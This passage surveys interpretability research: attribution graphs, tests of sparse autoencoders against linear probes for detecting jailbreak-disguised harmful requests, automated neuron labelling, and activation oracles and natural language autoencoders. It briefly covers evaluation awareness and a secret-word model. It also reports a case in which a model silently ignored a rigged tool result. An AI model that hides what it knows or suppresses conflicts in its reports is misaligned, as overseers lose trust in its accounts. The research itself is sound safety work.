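An attention head can do unrelated jobs in different texts, so it is a coarse unit of explanation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, uses features instead. Its attribution graphs show how features influence one another as the model goes from a prompt to the next token.

A sparse autoencoder can list the features in an activation, but it does not show how an MLP turns one set of features into another. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. This is also a network with a large dictionary of rarely active features, but they trained it to reproduce the MLPs' outputs instead of its own input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

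MLP output at layer n ≈ contributions from features at layers 1, 2, … n

Researchers trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million. When the 10-million-feature transcoder replaced the small model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that were easy for the original model to predict.

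A model that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for an explanation, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer, and fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

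A node in the graph is one of four things: a feature active at a particular token, the embedding of a token in the prompt, an error (the part the transcoder missed) or a possible output token. An edge is the direct effect of one node on another:

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

With attention and rescaling fixed, these effects add up. The sum of the edges into a feature determines how active it is, once it passes its threshold. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so an investigator cannot trace a path back past one.

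Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Software removes the least influential parts, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes and explaining about 20% less of the behaviour. That often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A researcher then labels the features and groups similar ones. In one prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym the model was writing, so the researchers treated the three features as one.

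*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operates at the same time.

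The researchers tested this in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model adds numbers and writes rhymes. In about half the poems they examined, features for a possible rhyming word were active before the model began the line. In one of these poems, suppressing the features for "rabbit" produced a line ending in "habit".

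These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

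Fixing the attention patterns also leaves a large gap in an attribution graph, which can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to that word. In the circuit for "Mary" and "John", the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so the graph would omit the step that best explains the answer.

Because the transcoder may work differently from the model it imitates, Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis. They measured how much removing one feature from the original model affected another, and compared this with the first feature's influence on the second in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. When they made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected version, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Short paths in a graph are therefore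 more trustworthy than long ones, but both need testing.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced free software that produces these graphs for popular models with public weights. Researchers outside the company can use it to check such claims on those models, but they still have to interpret each graph.

### Are sparse autoencoders useful in practice?

SAEs and transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and a good reconstruction does not prove that their features are the ones the network uses. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Some of the requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The final test used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

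The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Training one requires examples already labelled as harmful or harmless. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the difference.

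The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions, and it performed worse than a probe trained on the original activations. The SAE had apparently discarded information relevant to harmful intent. But the experiment doesn't show whether the SAE missed a concept that the model has, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe combines many other concepts.

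SAEs did help in one way, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before making the comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to rely on the brackets. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could detect such patterns about as well.

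*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, tested SAEs on artificial data for which the researchers knew the true features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well and still miss most of the features that produced it.

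Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority, but did not call SAEs useless. They expect SAEs to help investigate unexplained failures, where nobody yet knows what to look for. This is the best argument for SAEs, because a linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect and an SAE does not. The tests on harmful requests favoured the probe because the researchers knew what they wanted to find. Kantamneni and colleagues also don't rule out other uses, and say in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that a future form of SAE might do better. These are reasons to continue the research, but they don't show that current SAEs beat simpler methods at exploration.

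### The pragmatic turn

By late 2025, the Google DeepMind team had shifted its whole programme away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out a network's mechanisms in full. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests researchers can run on today's models. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its chain of thought, or using probes and steering, and designing something more complex only when these fail.

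*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being tested, where simple steering of the model's activations was more effective than complex methods. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, reported that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". His change of mind carries some weight because his team had worked on ambitious interpretability.

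Others think proxy tasks are too narrow a standard. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique published in 2026, describes basic research on neural networks as a slow bet whose benefits nobody can specify in advance, and objects to replacing it with work judged by a chosen measure. In the online discussion of the team's post, one commenter similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

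The comparison is a fair warning against judging all research by its immediate use. But it applies equally to every line of basic research, including those that fail, so it can't help a laboratory decide whether to spend its money on SAEs or something else. Proxy tasks at least let researchers find out when a method is worse than a simpler alternative, though researchers can only write tests for problems they have thought of.

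### What became of the 2025 targets

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He set the company a goal that by 2027 interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model. He also warned that extremely capable AI might arrive at about the same time, so researchers were racing against it.

The target date has not passed, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect the field to meet it. A method that gives insight into a quarter of short prompts falls far short of one that reliably finds most problems. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the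 serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

The survey also discusses whether understanding a model makes it safer. In a summary of the work, the University of Oxford says understanding alone does not solve the problem of safety, though it could help researchers find hidden behaviours and correct what a model has learned. The survey proposes judging an explanation by its accuracy, completeness, consistency, testability and clarity to human readers. The circuit in GPT-2 Small does well on clarity and testability but falls short on completeness, even though it covers only one kind of sentence in a small model.

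### Hours, features and prompts

Even with better methods, taking networks apart by hand would require a lot of labour. Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder has 30 million features. If a researcher spent one minute on each, labelling them would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 years at 1,800 working hours a year. Wiblin puts the number of researchers in mechanistic interpretability in the hundreds. If 300 of them did nothing else, they could finish in about a year. But one minute is very little time to read a feature's example texts and choose a label, let alone test it. At ten minutes each, the same group would need more than nine years, and Anthropic has already released several newer models since Claude 3.5 Haiku.

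Tracing prompts is slower still. If "a few hours" means three, one person could study 600 short prompts a year. If a quarter of them give satisfying insight, and the failures take as long as the successes, that is 150 explanations. All 300 researchers would produce 45,000 a year, far fewer than the number of prompts a popular chatbot receives in a day. Many of these researchers also have other work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, which mostly avoids such detailed tracing.

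This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats every prompt as a new problem. Wang and colleagues' circuit covers all the names and objects that fit their templates. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for feature connections that hold across many prompts. But the connections include a lot of interference, with large weights between features that are never active together, so an explanation of one prompt does not automatically extend to others.

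The work grows faster than the length of the text. Haiku's transcoder averages 235 active features per token, so a prompt of 20 tokens has about 4,700 and a chain of reasoning of 5,000 tokens has over a million. The chain of reasoning is 250 times as long as the prompt but has about 62,500 times as many possible pairs of features. Software can calculate the connections and discard most of them, but people still have to decide what the rest mean.

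Anthropic suggested in 2025 that AI might help researchers make sense of these graphs, but at the time it could not replace the researchers. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, though they generally found human labels more reliable. No automatic method of grouping features was good enough for all their case studies.

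## How does one language model describe the parts of another?

Labelling 30 million features by hand would take one person centuries, but a language model can read a few example texts and suggest a label in seconds. In May 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Most later work on labelling features adapts this procedure.

### Describe, predict and score

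In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons and to test the descriptions. As the explainer, GPT-4 received passages in which a neuron was highly active, with the activation at every token, and wrote a short description of the neuron, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*). As the simulator, it received only the description and the text of a passage, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

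According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and used the 20 that activated a neuron most to write its description. Neurons are active so rarely that a random sample of text may contain hardly any activity, so the researchers also scored descriptions on a mixture of random passages and passages that strongly activated the neuron.

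The correlation between true activations a and predictions p is:

r = Σ (a − mean of a)(p − mean of p) / √[ Σ (a − mean of a)² × Σ (p − mean of p)² ]

Suppose the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The means are 2.8 and 2. The top of the fraction is 52, and the two sums of squares are 60.8 and 80, so:

r = 52 / √(60.8 × 80) ≈ 0.75

The score is fairly high even though the description misses one of the two active tokens. If the text had 95 more tokens where both numbers were zero, the score would rise to about 0.80. A prediction of 0, 0, 4, 0 and 10, which finds both tokens but reverses which is stronger, scores 0.77. A reader who sees only the score can't tell these two kinds of error apart. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so predicting 1 instead of 10 at the third token still gives 0.75.

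Bills and colleagues also devised a stricter test, in which they replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's output changed:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with the neuron's average activation)

A score of 1 means the predictions can replace the real activations, and 0 means they do no better than a constant. This score takes much more computation than the correlation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

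The descriptions covered 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions and fell as the model being described got larger.

Part of the trouble was the choice to describe neurons. In one layer, where neurons scored 0.147 on average, the researchers searched for directions in activation space that were easier to describe. They alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it to fit the description, and the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average. Because the search optimised the score itself, this result shows that easily described directions exist, but not that GPT-2 XL uses them.

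### One neuron, several descriptions

A description can only reflect the texts that the explainer saw. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much this matters for BERT, a language model from Google. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer followed a different pattern in each source. On the website Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

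To find out how common this was, the researchers showed two annotators groups of ten sentences without saying which groups were random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of the random groups. But the patterns changed with the source of the text, and neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four collections. The sample was small, at 25 neurons. Random directions in activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

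Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Text from each source occupies its own region of activation space, and neighbouring sentences resemble each other, so the top ten sentences in almost any direction will have something in common. People wrote these descriptions, so using a more capable language model as the explainer would not solve the problem by itself. The model would also need text from several sources.

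### Errors among the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's most successful descriptions, using a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for places where the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the description.

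The neuron was active on 64% of the phrases that fitted its description (the precision), and 50% of the places where it was active fitted the description (the recall). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, the correlation between the original score and accuracy in the new test was −0.1. A correlation would be hard to detect because every neuron in the group had a high score, but the result does show that choosing only the very highest scores would not have helped.

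Huang and colleagues explain how a poor description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used ten passages, five where the neuron was most active and five at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the predictions for them are right. Only a random passage containing "2001" could expose the error. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of finding at least one among five is:

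1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

In the other 99.5% of cases the description gets full marks, although it is wrong about one of the two years.

The researchers also tested whether the neurons did what their descriptions suggested. If a set of neurons represents years, copying their values from "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tried this patching on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and places. For most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words had a far larger effect.

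This result is compatible with OpenAI's ablation test, which measures whether predicted activations can replace real ones in ordinary text. Huang and colleagues tested a stronger claim, that the neuron carries the concept the model needs for a task. Their failure to find a single neuron that changed an answer may reflect the limits of single neurons as much as those of GPT-4, because networks usually spread a concept over many neurons.

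Some descriptions were also too vague to test. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English. That would remove the ambiguity, but fewer people could read them.

### Detection and fuzzing

SAE features are a more promising target for short labels because each is supposed to have one meaning. They are also far more numerous, so the method has to be cheap. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a free pipeline for labeling them. Its explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, has public weights and receives 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature.

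If the passages all come from the top of the feature's range, the description is short and specific but doesn't fit weaker activations. If they are spread evenly over the range, the description can become too broad to be informative.

Simulation is expensive because the model must predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this effort is unnecessary, since an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text and the main question is whether it is active at all. They propose several cheaper tests, of which two are now common:

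- In detection, a model reads the description and a passage, and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage.
- In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marks fit the description.

In the five-token example, a description that covers only the third token passes detection, because the feature is active in that text. Fuzzing marks the fifth token too, so it is more likely to show that the description is incomplete. Detection is better at catching descriptions that are too broad. If a feature responds to "play" only in texts about theatre and the description is just "the word play", a model will wrongly predict that the feature is active in texts about football that use the word.

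One way to mark the answers is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages judged correctly + share of inactive passages judged correctly)

With 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones, a model that labels every passage "active" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is ½, the same as guessing. Other studies use the AUROC, the probability that a random active example gets a higher rating than a random inactive one, which is also ½ for guessing.

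*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that using detection and open models makes testing descriptions about 150 times cheaper than with OpenAI's method. Researchers can therefore check descriptions on many more passages, including those with weak activations, which a top-and-random sample mostly misses.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a network's weights with random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAE labels. They used Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every parameter with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In others they kept the learned embeddings or used the model as it was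 before training.

They then trained new SAEs on each version and took 100 features from each. Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the descriptions and judged them, mainly by fuzzing, so some errors may have gone unnoticed because the model repeated them when judging.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The gap between them was wider in small models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random embedding every time a token appeared, which destroyed the link between a token and its activations. Scores then fell to about chance, so the test can detect features that have no pattern.

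The labels for the random networks can still be accurate. A random network gives the same word the same embedding each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "trainers" or "papers", and a label that names the word predicts the feature's activity well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained networks, as one would expect of more abstract features, but not in the random networks, where features usually responded to one token or a few.

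A high average score therefore shows only that the descriptions predict when features are active. Before attributing that score to anything the network learned, researchers need to compare it with the score for a random version of the same network.

Randomising parts of the SAE, rather than the language model, also makes little difference to interpretability scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with parts held at or near random values scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

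### How reliable is a single score?

The test passages may give away the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied 1,001 fuzzing tests of 500 random GPT-2 Small features. The tests were stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features and their labels. Most of the active passages were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the middle token. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring.

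Neuronpedia did not keep the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks on inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880. A different rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, regardless of their positions.

OpenAI's data have a similar weakness. On a sample of 400 neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the neurons' actual activity. The released files list each neuron's five most active passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else scores higher, at 0.227.

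None of this proves that language models use such clues. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, and in the few fuzzing tests where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. But a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret when a rule that uses no information about the feature can score higher.

Chen's best evidence for the descriptions comes from passages cut at random points, so that position gives no clue to when a feature is active. With the right descriptions, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.331. When Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features, this fell to 0.013. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than most explainers, scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The descriptions contain information about when features are active, but far from enough to predict their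 activity precisely. The test covered 49 features of one small model.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured whether a feature keeps its score when researchers repeat the procedure with small changes. They used about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and calculated:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

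A value near 1 means each feature gets about the same score every time, while a value near 0 means the differences between features' scores are mostly noise.

| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of passages | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 | −0.02 and −0.05 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.30 and 0.13 | 0.57 and 0.44 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 | 0.86 and 0.93 |

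The first number in each pair is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues consider detection the most stable measure overall and advise against relying on fuzzing alone, because its scores change even when a description is only reworded. But for every measure, a new random sample of passages changed which features scored well. With detection and simulation, the ten best features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as little as they would by chance.

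Average scores vary less than scores for single features. The mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. This matters for the random-network result, because Heap and colleagues compared averages over 100 features and found that random and trained networks scored similarly on both detection and fuzzing. A high score for a single feature is a much less reliable reason to choose it for study.

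### Describing a feature by its effect

All the descriptions so far are input-based, meaning they describe which texts activate a neuron or feature but not what the model does as a result. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help the model count sentences, and the same input-based description would fit both.

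An output-based description states how a feature changes what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activate this feature have no simple pattern, and its input-based description scored only 0.6 in detection. The feature is much easier to describe from the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) also takes this approach.

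To score such a description, Paulo and colleagues have the target model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature changed. Another language model then estimates how probable the description is after reading each text:

score = average of [ log P(description | text with the feature changed) − log P(description | normal text) ]

If the probability of the description rises from 1% to 4%, that pair of texts contributes ln 4, or about 1.39. A pair contributes nothing when the description fits both texts equally well, even if the description sounds accurate.

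A large enough change to a feature can make a model repeat one word endlessly, which is easy to describe but not very informative. Comparisons are therefore fair only between interventions of equal strength. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities.

Output-based descriptions answer part of Huang and colleagues' criticism because they are derived from an intervention. They are also more useful for steering a model, but an auditor who wants to know when a feature becomes active still needs the input-based description. The two descriptions of a feature can differ and both be correct, so a label in a public database is easier to use if it states which kind it is.

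### The cost of labelling a large dictionary

Smaller models can reduce the cost further if researchers train them for the job. Heap and colleagues describe work by Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), who generated several descriptions of each neuron from different sets of examples, kept the highest-scoring ones, and used them to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B as an inexpensive explainer and simulator.

The quality of the training data limits what such a model learns. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's passages to predict activations from descriptions, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same network scored 0.438 when trained without descriptions, so most of the first score came from other clues. On passages cut at random points, the version with descriptions scored only 0.193. A model that learns to write descriptions from high-scoring examples can likewise learn the flaws in the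 score.

Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that describing a million features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $200. At that rate, describing the 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder would cost $6,000. The estimate excludes scoring the descriptions and assumes short passages. Features that depend on longer stretches of text need longer examples or a more capable explainer, and both cost more.

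Some features are active too rarely to label well. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% were active fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens of text, and 15% were never active. With text closer to the SAE's training data, these figures fell to 15% and 1%. The explainer can't describe a feature without examples, so a developer looking for an unusual behaviour may have to collect text in which that behaviour is likely to occur.

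More work can also go into each label. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which a language model designs tests of its own descriptions and revises them. A revised version ranked first for 64% to 83% of features on the system's own measures. Few projects need this much work for every feature in a dictionary. A researcher can search millions of quickly generated labels for likely candidates, then test the few that matter on new text and by intervention.

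## Can a model be trained to put activations into words?

A feature label describes one direction in activation space across many texts. To find out what a model represents at a single token, a researcher would have to combine the labels of all the features active there. Some researchers instead train a language model to take the activation as input and put it into words.

### Activation oracles

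An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Pan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 under the name LatentQA. They generated conversations with an assistant that had standing instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. They then trained a second model to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations, using the instructions as the source of the correct answers.

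Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on a wider range of tasks. Their oracle starts as a copy of the target model and receives a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which each of the first three question marks holds a place for one activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that place:

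h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, so the formula rescales v to the length of h. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples. They added yes-or-no questions from seven existing data sets and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The prediction task needs no labels, so its examples can come from any text.

One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best of the older methods that use the model's internals. The word was not in the prompts, and the oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models. For each test of this kind, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions, chose the better one using separate prompts, and reported its result.

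In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction. For example, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" gave different results on the same test. The oracles also confidently made things up. Asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated reason about how memorable a brand name was. The researchers think their narrow training data made both problems worse.

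An oracle may tend to choose whichever option comes last in a question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a simple precaution, which is to ask the oracle whether the target believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment" and then ask again with the options reversed.

It is harder to know where a correct answer came from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and answers from that text, so its answer may be a conclusion the target never drew. The paper proposes using better conversational data, giving the oracle activations from several layers and tokens at once, and training it on text the target wrote. These changes may reduce vague or invented answers, but the question can still suggest an answer.

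### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work mainly at Anthropic, published the method in May 2026. Slava Chalnev had independently developed a very similar one.

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so there are no right answers to train on. An NLA avoids this problem by training one model to describe the activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the target model, which stays unchanged.

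- The verbaliser reads a fixed prompt with one special token, whose embedding the software replaces with the activation. It then writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs, under 500 tokens in total.
- The reconstructor reads the explanation. It has only the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from, plus a final learned step that turns its result into a guess at the original activation.

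Training reduces the average squared distance between each activation h and its reconstruction ĥ:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the NLA has to recover its direction but not its size. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

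For example, suppose an activation had only two numbers and was (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. The average is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from each is 0.5. If the NLA's reconstructions are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), each squared error is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4, and the FVE is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. If training improves them to (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), the error falls to 0.08 and the FVE rises to 0.84.

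An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers begin with supervised training. They cut passages of text off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict the next words, focusing on what the model must be "thinking about". Claude is given only the text, not the activation, so its summary of the target model's thinking is a guess. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

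Reinforcement learning follows. At each step:

1. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and the explanation's reward is −‖h − ĥ‖².
3. The training software makes explanations with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
4. The reconstructor also trains on these explanations, with the original activation as the right answer.

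If three explanations lead to squared errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the verbaliser becomes more likely to write something like the third. A penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour helps keep the text readable. In early runs without Claude's summaries, the text sometimes became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

This stage raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the gains slow down. For Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens about each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

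A false explanation earns as much reward as a true one if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it equally well.

### Changing an output by editing an explanation

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can use it for causal interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They then ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's activation.

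When the intervention was strong enough, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. It might also have worked only by making the model more likely to write the words in the edited explanation.

A second experiment avoids this objection. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd answers more often than when they steered it with a random vector, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. This is better evidence that the explanation reflected something the model used. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was sensitive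 to small changes, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Replies in Russian

Anthropic used NLAs when it examined Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered an English prompt in another language, such as Russian. In one transcript, the explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply began and before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

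They then counted how often the explanations mentioned each language in five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The explanations mentioned the language of the coming reply early and often, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply mistakenly left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

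This is the most convincing of Anthropic's cases, because the faulty data exist whether or not the NLA is accurate. It would also have been hard to know what to ask an activation oracle, since nobody had yet thought of the user's supposed first language as a cause.

### The ignored tool result

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

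According to the NLA's explanations, the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and went back to that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, and when it wrote its answer, it attended more to this earlier result than to the tool's output.

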